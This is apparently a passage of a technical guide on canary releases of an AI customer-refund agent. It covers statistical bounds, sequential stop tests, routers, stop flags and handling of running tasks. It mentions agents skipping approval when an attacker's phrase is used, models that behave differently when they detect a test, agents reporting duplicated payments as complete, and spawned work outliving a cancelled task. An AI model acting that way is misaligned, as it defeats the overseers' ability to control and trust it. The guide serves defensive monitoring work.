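Independence makes the calculation valid, but the bound also assumes that the canary's tasks resemble those the candidate will get after release, and that the shop would have noticed a violation in any canary task.

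A canary without violations may have missed some kinds of customers entirely. Suppose 0.5% of requests come from customers who bought through a reseller, whose orders are stored differently. At full release, that is 100 tasks a day. A random sample of 200 tasks has a 37% chance of containing none of them. If the shop runs its canary only on customers in one country and the resellers are all in another, the canary will never include these customers, however long it runs. Similarly, Google's workbook says that a canary of a web service needs more traffic to be representative when requests are more varied.

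**Rarely used permissions.** The candidate can break the approval rule only when a refund exceeds $50, which happens in one of every 20 tasks in the shop's illustrative traffic. A canary of 200 tasks therefore contains about 10 such refunds. If all 10 are clean, the upper bound on the violation rate is 26%, so the candidate could still be skipping approval for a quarter of large refunds. The shop should always calculate the bound from the number of tasks in which a violation was possible. For a tool that the candidate never used during the canary, that number is zero and there is no bound.

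The violation rate depends partly on what customers do, so it can rise after release if attackers learn how to exploit the candidate. Suppose a certain phrase always persuades the candidate to skip approval, and one customer in 1,000 happens to use it, for a violation rate of 0.1%. If someone posts the phrase on a forum after the release and one customer in 20 tries it, the rate rises to 5%, even though the candidate hasn't changed. A five-hour canary gives attackers little time to find such a phrase. The limit of one task per customer weakens the evidence further, because each attacker gets only one try.

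**Delayed harm.** An unapproved refund shows up within a minute, but a customer whose address the candidate disclosed may not find out for weeks. A wrong note in the candidate's memory does nothing until a later task retrieves it. The absence of complaints at the end of a five-hour canary is almost no evidence against harms like these. The shop has to wait, and even then the count is incomplete. If half of the harmed customers complain within a week, then 200 tasks without a complaint a week later bound the rate at 3%, rather than the 1.5% that would apply if all of them complained by then.

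**Undetected violations.** The shop makes the same correction for any detector that misses some violations, dividing the bound by the share it catches. If the detector misses 17% of violations, as gu-log reports for Anthropic's classifier, 200 tasks without an alarm give a bound of 1.8%. If it misses 81%, as BestHub reports for the same product in a harder test, the bound is 7.8%. Some violations have no detector. When a customer is wrongly refused a refund and gives up, the record looks like an ordinary refusal. Lonkar notes that no finite set of measurements can protect a capability that nobody measures.

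### Three ways to look where ordinary traffic doesn't

The easiest way for a team to look for these cases is to change which live tasks the candidate gets. Suppose the shop fills half of its 200 places with requests for more than $50, and all 200 tasks finish without a violation. The upper bound on skipped approvals then falls from 26% of large refunds to 3%, or from about 260 a day at full release to 30. The likely loss goes up, but the exposure cap still holds because it already assumes a loss of $100 on every task.

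Deliberate sampling weakens the evidence about ordinary tasks. The canary now contains 100 of them where a random sample would have had 190, so the bound for a fault that occurs only in ordinary tasks rises from 1.6% to 3%. Deliberate sampling also helps only with risks that someone thought of. For example, a shop that doesn't know its reseller orders are stored differently won't ask for more of them.

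Shadow runs provide far more tasks, with no exposure if the isolation holds. The shop could copy 3,000 of the incumbent's requests in under four hours. Because the inputs are real, rare types of customers appear in their usual proportions. The log records an attempt to pay without approval just as it would in live work.

For an agent, though, a shadow run becomes less realistic after the first few steps. If the incumbent asked a customer for an order number and the candidate asks for a photograph, no customer is there to send one, so the team must invent the reply or end the task. Google warns that even for web services, copied traffic can distort results when the test shares something with the live system, such as a cache that the duplicate requests keep unusually full. A violation in a shadow run is still good evidence against the candidate, unless an implausible simulated reply provoked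 it, but a clean run is weaker evidence in its favour.

*Planted tasks* are invented cases with a known right answer that staff mix in with the real ones. For the refund agent, staff could set up test customers whose refunds go to an account the shop owns. Staff can then test the agent on a reseller order, a request for $51 or a message that imitates an attacker, without waiting for a real one.

One well-designed test case can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary tasks. In Kaur's example, a bad system fails a test 90% of the time and a good one fails it 10% of the time, so a single pass multiplies the odds that the system is good by nine. If the bad system fails ordinary prompts 0.1% of the time and the good one 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 passes to get the same evidence. But a test that both systems fail 90% of the time provides no evidence, however hard it looks. Kaur's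 percentages are illustrative, and a team with a new test won't know its own. It can get a rough idea of them by running the test on earlier versions of the agent that are known to have the fault.

Planted tasks can also miss violations. Google finds that artificial traffic exercises most of the code but reproduces accumulated state poorly. A test customer created on Monday, for example, has no five-year history of orders and disputes. Kaur notes that some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. If the candidate follows the rules whenever a customer looks artificial, 100 planted tasks all reflect that one habit and show little about what it does with real customers.

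### Why the counts can't be pooled

Suppose the shop finishes with 200 clean live tasks, 3,000 clean shadow tasks and 100 clean planted ones. The live tasks alone give a bound of 3/200, or 1.5%. Pooling all three kinds of task would misleadingly lower the bound to 3/3,300, or 0.09%.

The sum would be valid only if the violation rate were the same in all three settings. Kaur stresses that such a rate isn't a property of the model alone. It also depends on how testers choose the cases, what they count as a violation and what threats they have in mind. Kept apart, the same results look like this (all counts are illustrative):

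| Evidence | Clean cases | 95% upper bound | What the bound describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live canary, random sample | 200 | 1.5% | Live tasks of the same kind |
| Refunds above $50 within it | 10 | 26% | Approval of large refunds in live work |
| Shadow run | 3,000 | 0.1% | Copied requests with simulated replies |
| Planted tasks | 100 | None | Only the cases that staff wrote |

The planted tasks don't provide a bound on the violation rate because staff chose them instead of sampling them at random. Another 100 cases might have gone differently.

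The shop can't count deliberately chosen live tasks together with random ones either, but it can combine the results by weighting each group by its share of traffic. In the half-and-half canary, the 3% bound on skipped approvals applies to large refunds, which are 5% of traffic, so the bound is 0.15% of all tasks. Dividing 3 by all 200 tasks would have given 1.5%, which is ten times too high for skipped approvals and half the correct figure for a fault confined to ordinary tasks.

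No such weights exist for shadow runs, because it is unknown what share of live behaviour a simulation reproduces. The shop could run the incumbent both in shadow and live, and compare how often it breaks the rules. Similar rates would be reassuring, but the candidate may respond to simulated replies differently from the incumbent. Lonkar requires a separate calibration for each candidate for a similar reason.

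More data doesn't fix this kind of mismatch. Lonkar simulated a release rule that measures how much a scoring method overrates candidates on a calibration sample, then uses the result to correct the scores on another sample. When the samples matched, the rule accepted no harmful candidate in 3,000 simulated release campaigns, which bounds the failure rate at about 0.1% by the formula above. Lonkar then made the scores 0.25 too high, while the calibration sample showed an error of only 0.05. The rule accepted at least one harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns, even though each sample had 100,000 observations.

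## How can a monitor tell a regression from chance?

One confirmed violation of a hard gate is enough to stop a canary, because the permitted rate is zero. Many other measures have a normal rate above zero. Suppose the incumbent tries to do something outside its task, such as opening another customer's order, in one task out of 1,000, and the gateway blocks the attempt. (All figures for the shop are illustrative.) A candidate that was no worse would average one blocked attempt a day in a 5% canary, so a single attempt is weak evidence of a regression.

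A high fixed limit doesn't solve this. One suggested rule in the catalogue of stop triggers is to stop if more than 10 of the last 200 tasks contained a blocked attempt. A candidate with ten times the normal rate would average two such tasks in 200 and have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding 10. The shop needs a test that triggers on two or three attempts only when they come close together.

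### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test calculates how often two equally good versions would differ by at least the observed amount. If this probability, called the p-value, is below 5%, the difference counts as significant. Two equally good versions therefore have a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm if the team runs the test once, on an amount of data it chose beforehand. Rerunning the test every hour raises that chance, because each run can trigger a false alarm.

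*Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) examines how quickly the false alarms add up. The table uses figures from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) for equally spaced tests of a measure that follows a bell curve.

| Number of looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm at 5% per look | Level per look that restores 5% overall |
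|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | not given |

Five tests on separate data, each at the 5% level, would give at least one false alarm 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Five looks at accumulating data give one 14% of the time, because each look reuses the data from the earlier ones. The chance keeps rising with more looks, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain.

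For yes-or-no results, a table in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* shows that testing after each of the first ten pairs of observations raises the false-alarm rate only to 5.5%, because hardly any outcome of so few pairs can be significant. Testing after each of the first 100 pairs raises it to 23%.

Repeated testing is common in canaries and can cause many false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix kept rerunning tests designed to be run once, hoping to catch problems early in a canary. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical, and ran two standard tests after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. One test raised a false alarm in 64 of the canaries and the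 other in 57.

Switching to Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a starting belief, doesn't automatically prevent the false alarms caused by repeated checks. In the simulations in *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026), an ordinary test's false-alarm rate rose from about 5% with one analysis to around 40% with an analysis after each observation. A Bayesian analysis with a vague starting belief did about as badly.

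Pocock's remedy is to fix the number of looks beforehand and require stronger evidence at each, as in the last column of the table. His example is a trial that compared two drug combinations for lymphoma and was analysed five times. At the fifth look, the difference was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the stricter 1.58% level his method required, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive.

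Planning a fixed number of looks at the data works for a trial whose organizers meet twice a year. In a canary, a team that plans five looks leaves the candidate running between them, however bad the results become. If the fifth look is inconclusive, the plan doesn't allow for a sixth.

### A test that can run after every task

Abraham Wald published a test for continuous checking in 1945. It had been used to check the quality of wartime production, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*. The test compares two specific possibilities by keeping a running score of how much better one explains the data than the other.

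For the refund agent, the two possibilities are the normal rate of blocked out-of-scope attempts, 0.1% of tasks, and a suspected rate of 1%. After each finished task, the monitor divides the probability of the result under the suspected rate by its probability under the normal rate:

- A task with a blocked attempt is ten times as likely under the suspected rate (0.01 ÷ 0.001), so it multiplies the evidence by 10.
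- A clean task is slightly less likely under the suspected rate (0.99 ÷ 0.999), so it multiplies the evidence by about 0.991.

The evidence starts at 1, and the controller stops admissions when it reaches 20. After *k* tasks with an attempt and *c* clean ones,

evidence = 10ᵏ × (0.99 ÷ 0.999)ᶜ

Suppose the first 59 tasks are clean, which lowers the evidence to 0.59. Task 60 contains a blocked attempt and raises it to 5.9. Another 69 clean tasks reduce it to 3.1. Task 130 contains a second attempt, which raises the evidence to 31, and admissions stop.

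One attempt can never stop the canary, because it can raise the evidence to at most 10 and a stop requires 20. The table shows how many clean tasks can occur with the evidence still reaching 20.

| Tasks with a blocked attempt | Evidence without any clean tasks | Most clean tasks that still allow a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | None: the evidence never reaches 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 177 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 432 |
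| 4 | 10,000 | 686 |

Within the cap of 200 tasks, a candidate with the normal rate has about a 1.4% chance of triggering a stop, and one with a 1% rate has a 54% chance. The test therefore misses nearly half of the candidates it is meant to detect, mainly because a candidate with a 1% rate averages only two attempts in 200 tasks. It catches worse candidates much sooner. At a 5% rate, the second attempt would come after 40 tasks on average.

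The result also depends on the suspected rate the shop chose. If the candidate's true rate is 0.3%, three times the normal rate, the clean tasks lower the evidence faster than the attempts raise it. At any true rate below about 0.39%, the evidence tends to shrink however long the canary runs. A shop that wants to detect a threefold rise should test for one, which takes more data.

A long clean record can also delay the alarm. After 1,000 clean tasks the evidence has fallen to about 0.0001, so if the candidate's memory then picked up a bad note, it would take six attempts in quick succession to bring the evidence up to 20. The shop could restart the evidence at 1 every 200 tasks, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so a long canary would need a higher threshold. Capping the canary at 200 tasks largely avoids the problem.

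### Why a threshold of 20 limits false alarms

The test behaves like a fair bet. If the candidate's true rate is the normal 0.1%, the average multiplier for the next task is

0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × (0.99 ÷ 0.999) = 0.01 + 0.99 = 1

So the evidence goes up and down, but on average the next task leaves it where it is.

Suppose 1,000 shops each run a canary on a candidate with the normal rate. Each shop starts with $1 and multiplies its balance by the same factors as its evidence, but stops and keeps the money if it reaches $20. Because the bets are fair, the shops' combined balance at any time is $1,000 on average. If more than 50 shops reached $20 on average, those shops alone would hold more than $1,000, which is impossible because no balance can be negative. So on average, at most 50 of the 1,000 shops, or 5%, ever reach the threshold.

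*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) shows that a team that stops when the evidence reaches 1/*u* has a false-alarm probability of at most *u*, no matter how often it checks or how long it continues. For a limit of 1%, the threshold would be 100. The paper uses a general result that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939.

The limit covers every canary whose evidence ever reaches 20, so the stop remains valid even if the evidence later falls. Suppose the evidence reaches 21.5 after two attempts and 170 clean tasks, with about 14 tasks still running. If those all finish clean, the evidence drops to 18.9. These late results are useful for the investigation, but they don't cancel the alarm. Pocock describes the same difficulty in cancer trials, where results from patients already enrolled can change the comparison after the trial stops.

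The argument depends on an accurate estimate of the normal rate. If the true rate is 0.3%, perhaps because a holiday brings more confused requests, a candidate as good as the incumbent has about a 10% chance of triggering a stop within 200 tasks, instead of 1.4%. The argument can also fail if several attempts share one cause, such as a burst of similar requests after a product recall.

### Comparing with the incumbent at the same time

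The shop doesn't need an old estimate of the normal rate if it counts the incumbent's attempts during the canary. Lindon and Malek explain this with Wald's example of testers who want to know whether a modified gun is more accurate than the original. Gusts of wind change the chance of hitting the target from one shot to the next. If the testers fire both guns at the same moment, the wind affects both equally, and they can compare hits without measuring the wind.

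In a 5% canary, the shop randomly assigns one task in 20 to the candidate. If both versions are equally prone to blocked attempts, the next attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of coming from the candidate. That chance stays the same even if a product recall triples the rate of blocked attempts for both versions, so the test uses only which version made each attempt.

If the candidate's rate is ten times the incumbent's, its share of the attempts rises from 1 in 20 to 10 in 29, or about 34%. Each attempt by the candidate then multiplies the evidence by 6.9, and each attempt by the incumbent multiplies it by 0.69. Two attempts by the candidate are enough to reach a threshold of 20 if the incumbent has made no more than two, and three are enough if it has made no more than seven.

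This protection makes the monitor somewhat less sensitive. In the five hours the candidate takes to reach 200 tasks, the incumbent handles 3,800 and makes about four attempts. At that point, a stop would require three attempts by the candidate, whereas two would often have been enough if the shop had known the normal rate for certain.

Lindon and Malek's own test averages the evidence over many possible shares instead of relying on a single suspected rate, so any lasting difference eventually triggers the alarm, although a small one may take a very long time. The test also extends to more than two versions. At a large streaming company, it took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices. The monitor counted messages reporting that a video had started, and the new version sent too few. Engineers aborted the canary and identified the bug.

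The same article describes an experiment on two versions of a sign-up page in which the analysts first assumed that each version's success rate was constant. The ranges they calculated at different times eventually had no value in common, which would be very unlikely if the rates were constant. Comparing the two versions under the same changing conditions worked as expected, and the analysts could have used this method to identify the better page after about one week instead of nine.

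A simultaneous control protects only against changes that affect both versions in the same proportion. If the shop sent one country's requests to the candidate and another's to the incumbent, a holiday in the first country could look like a regression. Randomly assigning requests from the same stream to the two versions prevents this.

### Netflix's canary tests

Blocked attempts are easy to count, but handling time and refund amounts can get worse in ways that a count or an average doesn't show. Lindon and colleagues give the example of the delay between pressing play and the start of a video. A new version could leave the average delay unchanged while making very long waits more common. Viewers with slow connections, whom Netflix already risks losing, would suffer most.

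Their method therefore compares the whole distribution of delays. For each version, it plots a curve showing the share of videos that started within each length of delay, and puts an uncertainty band around the curve. Each band has a 95% chance of containing the true curve throughout the canary, whereas an ordinary 95% band has that chance only at one moment chosen beforehand. Developers can therefore check the results as often as they like. The gate raises the alarm as soon as the new version's band is entirely below the old version's band at any length of delay.

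A second rule lets a canary end without an alarm. Developers set a tolerance, which is the largest difference they consider unimportant. The test stops once the bands rule out a harmful difference larger than the tolerance. Without this rule, a test of two identical versions would usually run forever.

Continuous checking requires a wider confidence band. At 95% confidence with 1,000 observations, the published formulas give a band of 8.7 percentage points on either side of the estimated curve, compared with 4.3 for a band that is valid for only one check. Continuous checking needs about four times as much data to match the narrower band.

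Lindon and colleagues describe two canaries, both with a false-alarm limit of 1% and a randomly chosen control group that kept the old version:

- In the first, the new version made videos start more slowly. The gate detected this after about 65 seconds. At 100 seconds, the estimated increase in the median delay was between 11 and 255 milliseconds, and at the 75th percentile it was between 51 and 635 milliseconds.
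- In the second, a bug stopped playback on several devices. Failed starts have no delay to measure, so the gate compared the time between successful starts, which grew longer under the new version. It detected the change in 11.08 seconds.

In both cases the gate alerted the developers. The engineers said Netflix's earlier one-time tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. In the simulation of 100 identical pairs, the new method raised no false alarms. These results suggest that the method is fast and controls false alarms, but two selected cases aren't enough to estimate how many regressions it misses.

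The speed also depends on Netflix's traffic. The refund shop sends the candidate one task every 86 seconds, so after 65 seconds it would probably not have sent the first. With 200 tasks from the candidate and 3,800 from the incumbent, an alarm at the 5% level under the formulas requires a gap of about 24 percentage points between the two observed curves. For example, if half of the incumbent's tasks finished within 20 minutes, the candidate's share would have to fall to about 26% to set off the alarm. With 3,000 tasks from the candidate and 57,000 from the incumbent, a gap of about 6 points would be enough.

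Slow traffic also causes a problem for the second kind of test, which assumes that the time between successful events follows the same pattern throughout the test. That assumption is reasonable for 11 seconds of heavy traffic, but not for a shop that is busy at noon and quiet at 4 a.m. In such cases, Lindon and colleagues suggest comparing each version's share of the events, as Lindon and Malek do.

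### Several metrics at once

If a monitor tracks ten independent measures, each with a 5% limit on false alarms, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the measures, which gives each one a 0.5% limit and raises its threshold from 20 to 200.

Two blocked attempts are then never enough, because they can't raise the evidence above 100. Three are enough with up to 177 clean tasks. The chance of catching a candidate with a 1% rate within 200 tasks falls from 54% to about 27%.

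So adding measures that nobody would act on makes the important ones less sensitive. For trials with several outcomes, Pocock advises giving one priority and using the rest as an informal check. The shop could also divide the 5% unequally. If it gave 3% to blocked attempts and split the other 2% among the nine remaining measures, the threshold for blocked attempts would be 33, and two blocked attempts would be enough to reach it with up to 121 clean tasks.

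Large companies that run many canaries may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false. Lindon and colleagues designed their test to produce p-values that stay valid under continuous checking, so that these p-values can be used in standard methods for controlling that share. Lonkar takes a stricter approach and divides a single error budget among all metrics and successive candidates.

Hard gates with deterministic checks don't need a share of this budget, because an unapproved $80 refund is a violation however many measures the shop monitors.

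### When the scores themselves are biased

These tests all protect against chance, but not against a measurement that is wrong in the same direction every time. For example, a language model that judges whether each refund request was resolved might count a warm message as a solution. If the candidate writes warmer messages than the incumbent, this bias favours the candidate. A bias that affected both versions equally would cancel out in the comparison, but this one would not, and more tasks would only make the shop more confident in the wrong result.

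Lonkar simulated the problem with invented scores in 3,000 release campaigns. Each campaign considered ten candidates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, a good candidate's true score was 0.25 above the incumbent's, and a harmful candidate's was 0.10 below. To be accepted, a candidate had to show an improvement of at least 0.05, after allowing for sampling error.

When the scoring method overrated every candidate by 0.25, a harmful candidate appeared to be 0.15 better than the incumbent. A rule that relied on the scores accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain only good candidates by chance, so the rule failed in practically every campaign that included a harmful one. The number of failures was the same with 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 observations in each sample.

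With a bias of 0.10, a harmful candidate appeared no better than the incumbent, and the same rule accepted no harmful candidates. The near-total failure therefore depends on a bias large enough to lift a harmful candidate above the threshold. The simulation doesn't show how often real judges are that biased.

Lonkar's calibrated rule measures bias in the scores on a separate sample, using a more trustworthy reference such as a fixed program or a panel of people. It then subtracts a cautious upper estimate of that bias from the candidate's apparent improvement. When the samples matched, the rule accepted no harmful candidate at any of the three bias levels or sample sizes.

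The drawback of calibration is that it requires more data. With 5,000 observations in each sample, the calibrated rule accepted between 52.6% and 76.2% of the good candidates, depending on the bias, while the uncalibrated rule accepted all of them. With 20,000 observations in each sample, both rules accepted all the good candidates.

Those good candidates were far above the threshold, and smaller improvements take more data. If a candidate's true improvement exceeds the required margin by 0.10, Lonkar's deliberately cautious planning formula requires 84,564 observations for each of three tests: 16,913 to measure the improvement and 67,651 to measure the bias. A 5% canary that receives 1,000 tasks a day would need about 12 weeks to supply that many, and a reference panel would have to score most of them.

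Lonkar's framework does this before the canary, when a team can use prepared cases and no customer is at risk. During the canary, the shop can still look for a large bias by having staff judge a random sample of both versions' tasks without knowing which version handled each. If the judge model rates the candidate 15 points higher and the staff see no difference, the shop shouldn't use the judge's scores to compare the two versions. It could still use the count of blocked attempts, which comes from the gateway's log rather than the judge.

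## What happens to new and running tasks when a stop fires?

In the refund trace, the comparison program raises the alarm at 10:09, a minute after the candidate paid $80 for a broken lamp without approval. From then on, new requests have to go to the incumbent. The candidate also has 14 tasks in progress, and some of them may be about to pay refunds too. (All figures for the shop are illustrative.)

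### The admission rule

A *router* is the program that assigns each new request to a version. The shop's router can follow a short rule:

```
for each new request:
    if the random draw picks the incumbent:   use the incumbent

    in one indivisible step:
        if the stop flag is on:               use the incumbent
        if the last monitor report is more than 2 minutes old:
            turn the stop flag on;            use the incumbent
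        if the count has reached 200:         use the incumbent
        add 1 to the count, record the task;  use the candidate

    if that step fails or gives no answer:    use the incumbent
```

The router sends a task to the incumbent whenever it can't confirm that the candidate may take it. This happens if the database that holds the stop flag is down, because the router can't check whether a stop is in force. It also happens if the database counts a task toward the canary's limit of 200 but its reply is lost. The canary then runs one task fewer than its limit allows, which is harmless.

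The middle step must be *atomic*, meaning that no other program can change the flag or the count partway through. Otherwise the controller could turn the flag on just after the router finds it off, and the router would still admit the task. Two routers could also both read a count of 199 and each admit a task, bringing the total to 201. Most databases can prevent this with a conditional update, which adds 1 to the count only if the flag is off and the count is below 200.

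The two-minute limit on monitor reports makes missing data stop admissions, like any other trigger.

### How ten routers share 200 admissions

A single count works as long as every router can reach it. If the shop runs ten routers in different cities, each request has to wait for a distant database, and a network fault can halt the canary. The shop can avoid this by dividing the cap in advance. Each router keeps its own count and admits at most 20 tasks, so the total can't exceed 200 even if the routers lose contact with one another.

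Database researchers call this technique escrow. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) describes a counter that works this way. Each copy of the database uses its own share freely and, when that runs out, either rejects further requests or gets more from another copy. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) gives the example of a health budget divided among pharmacies and hospitals, where one pharmacy can give part of its share to another.

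A quiet router could likewise give 5 of its 20 admissions to a busy one, but it has to subtract them before the busy router adds them. If the transfer message then gets lost, the canary can admit only 195 tasks, whereas the opposite order could allow 205. The safety argument in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) depends on the same principle, that no copy ever records more usage rights than it owns.

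A restart can let a router exceed its admission limit. If a router uses 12 of its 20 admissions, crashes and comes back with a fresh 20, it can admit 32 tasks in total. To prevent this, it has to save its count before it sends each task. If a router is lost for good, its replacement gets no admissions unless the shop can establish how many the old one used.

Fixed allotments enforce the cap but don't notify routers of a stop. A router that loses its connection at 10:08 will miss the 10:09 alarm. It will also miss monitor reports, so if it keeps its own flag and applies the two-minute limit itself, it will stop admitting tasks at about 10:10. Each router sends the candidate a task only about every 14 minutes, so the disconnected router would probably admit none in the meantime.

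### Why a stop must not clear itself

One of the shop's triggers stops the canary if the candidate pays out more than $2,500 in an hour. After the stop, the candidate gets no new tasks, and its hourly total soon falls to zero. If the flag reset whenever the total fell below the limit, the candidate would start getting tasks again with the fault still there, and the canary would alternate between stopping and overspending until it reached its cap.

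A stop therefore has to stay in force until someone with authority resets it, under conditions the team set beforehand. The flag also has to survive a crash, so the controller should save it to disk and start with admissions stopped if it can't read the saved value.

Each alarm needs its own entry. The lamp refund and a gap in the log might both trigger a stop within a minute. An engineer who repairs the log and clears that alarm must not restart the canary while the refund is still unexplained.

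### Judgment and traffic control at Google

Google uses separate programs to judge a canary and to direct its traffic. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the judging program, CAS, which only observes. A rollout tool sets up the canary and calls CAS to check whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control. CAS returns PASS or FAIL, or NONE if it can't reach a verdict. The rollout tool then expands the canary, rolls it back or alerts a person.

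This separation lets one service evaluate releases for many rollout tools. At the time, CAS evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It omits confidence scores by design, because each tool would then need its own logic for deciding which scores justify action. The separation is also safer, because a program that can't change live systems can't release anything itself, even if its verdict is wrong. In the refund shop, the router only has to read a flag, so engineers can replace a detector without changing the router's code.

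A verdict has no effect unless someone acts on it, and Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which users ignored a failure and pushed a broken release. Rollout tools also need a rule for NONE, which they commonly treat as a failure to reach CAS. For a hard gate, the shop should treat NONE as a stop. CAS needs at least five minutes of data for a comparison, so a detector that finds an unapproved refund should be able to turn on the flag directly.

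CAS also learns which differences are normal for a service, which reduces false alarms. But if a user keeps retrying a dangerous release, CAS eventually classifies its behaviour as normal and stops flagging it. That may be tolerable for a soft metric such as response time, but a hard gate should never become easier to pass because a candidate keeps failing it.

### Five separate interventions

"Stopping the agent" can mean several things, and each leaves something running.

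| Action | Effect | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Admission stop | New requests go to the incumbent | The 14 running tasks can pay refunds |
| Write freeze | Tools refuse any call that pays, sends or changes something | A payment already on its way can go through |
| Cancellation | The program running the task ends it | Other agents that the task started can continue |
| Credential revocation | Other systems reject the candidate's access keys | Jobs that use another program's key can run |
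| Rollback | The incumbent's prompt, tools and settings replace the candidate's | Nothing that the candidate has already done changes |

Every stop trigger should prevent new tasks from being assigned to the candidate agent. If the candidate makes an unapproved payment, the controller should also freeze its payments. The payment service has to enforce this freeze, because an instruction in the prompt would work only if the agent obeyed it, and the agent has just broken a rule.

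Revoking a task's credentials blocks reads as well as writes, so the task can no longer check whether its payment succeeded. Staff then have to check with the payment service. If the canary and the incumbent share an access key, revoking it shuts down both, so each version needs its own key.

### The 14 running tasks

Suppose that at 10:09, eight of the 14 tasks haven't reached a decision. One has requested a payment and is waiting for a reply. The other five, including the lamp task, have settled the refund and only need to send the customer a confirmation.

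The shop could let all 14 **finish**. Customers would notice nothing, but the candidate could pay out up to $800 on the eight undecided tasks and might not ask for approval. Letting tasks finish makes sense if a soft metric such as slow handling triggered the stop, but is a poor choice after an unapproved payment.

If the tasks **pause before the next write**, they can keep reading orders but stop at the first call that would change something. Staff can then see what each task was about to do. If three of the eight were about to pay large refunds without approval, the lamp case was not an isolated error. But customers wait during the pause, and information goes out of date. A task that resumes three hours later must read the order again, because the customer may have received the refund by phone. Each pause therefore needs a deadline, such as 30 minutes.

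The five confirmation messages would pause too, since a message also counts as a write. After the lamp refund, staff could release them quickly because the alarm concerned payments. After a leaked address, holding outgoing messages would matter most.

The shop could **cancel** the tasks, which is the right choice if the candidate is trying to get around its controls. But 13 customers would hear nothing more, and those already refunded might ask again. The fourteenth might still receive money, because ending the task doesn't recall a payment request. The shop should save the state of each task before ending it, or nobody will know which payments to check.

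Finally, the shop could **transfer** the undecided tasks to the incumbent. The incumbent should start from the customer's original request and the records in other systems, because the candidate's notes may be wrong. For example, a false record in them of staff approval for a refund might lead the incumbent to pay it. Starting afresh may mean asking a customer the same question twice, but that is a minor inconvenience.

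A combination of responses works best after the lamp alarm. The controller freezes payments, the incumbent takes over the eight undecided tasks, and staff release the five confirmations. The task with an outstanding payment stays on hold until the payment service returns the payment's result.

### Why a transfer can pay a customer twice

Suppose the candidate requested a $40 refund at 10:08 and the connection timed out. At 10:10 the incumbent takes over, checks the payment record, finds no refund and pays the $40. The first request, delayed in a queue, goes through at 10:11, so the customer receives $80 in total.

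Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't fully solve this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can be delayed. A delayed request looks exactly like a lost one until it arrives, so an agent that always repeats lost requests will also repeat some delayed ones.

The standard remedy is an *idempotency key*, a reference number sent with each request. The payment service carries out a request with a given key at most once, and returns the original result if the key arrives again. If the incumbent repeated the refund with the candidate's key, the customer would get a single $40 refund, whichever request arrived first.

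Li tested nine recent models on simulated billing, email and other services, in 25,930 runs. When a request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the strongest models, told to act exactly once, checked before retrying and caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the same models caused duplicates in 56% of runs. Across the tests, offering a key on every write reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent left out the key on its first attempt or changed it when retrying. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, so the shop has to look for duplicates in the payment record.

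An agent restored from a saved state is also likely to change the key. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a transfer at a simulated bank, then restored the agent to a point just before the transfer. The agent repeated the transfer with a new reference, and the bank accepted it as a new transaction. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The trials used one model and one agent product, but the cause is general because a restored agent writes its request from scratch.

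Ordinary software should therefore create the key. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) derives the key from chosen fields of the request and returns the first result for any repeat within 24 hours. The shop could derive the key from the order number and the item. It should leave out the agent version so that the candidate and the incumbent produce the same key. It should also leave out the amount so that a second refund of $38 doesn't count as a new request. The payment service should keep keys for longer than any task can remain on hold. With a 24-hour limit, a task paused on Friday could issue the refund again on Monday.

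### Work that continues after the task ends

Cancelling a task may leave other work running. Suppose the candidate started a second agent to ask the courier about a parcel, and scheduled a refund for Thursday, when the parcel should come back. If a stop cancels the main task on Monday, the second agent keeps writing to the courier, and on Thursday the scheduler pays the refund with its own access key.

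The shop can prevent this by attaching the original task number and agent version to everything the task starts. One command can then stop all of it. The scheduler can check the stop flag both when the agent creates a job and when the job is due. A child agent also needs a share of its parent's budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a way to divide budgets among agents in advance, as the ten routers divide their admissions, and to record who delegated what to whom.

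The shop can restore the candidate's memory from the copy it saved when the canary began and keep the newer notes as evidence. If the incumbent could read the same notes, staff also have to find out which of its tasks used them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so that staff can trace a bad note to a limited list of actions to repair. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

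Restoring an agent's memory can also bring back an approval it has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that uses a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. Someone then restores the agent to the moment before the deletion and tells it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion went through in both trials against a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected the reuse. The refund shop's payment service needs a similar list.

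### What can the shop undo?

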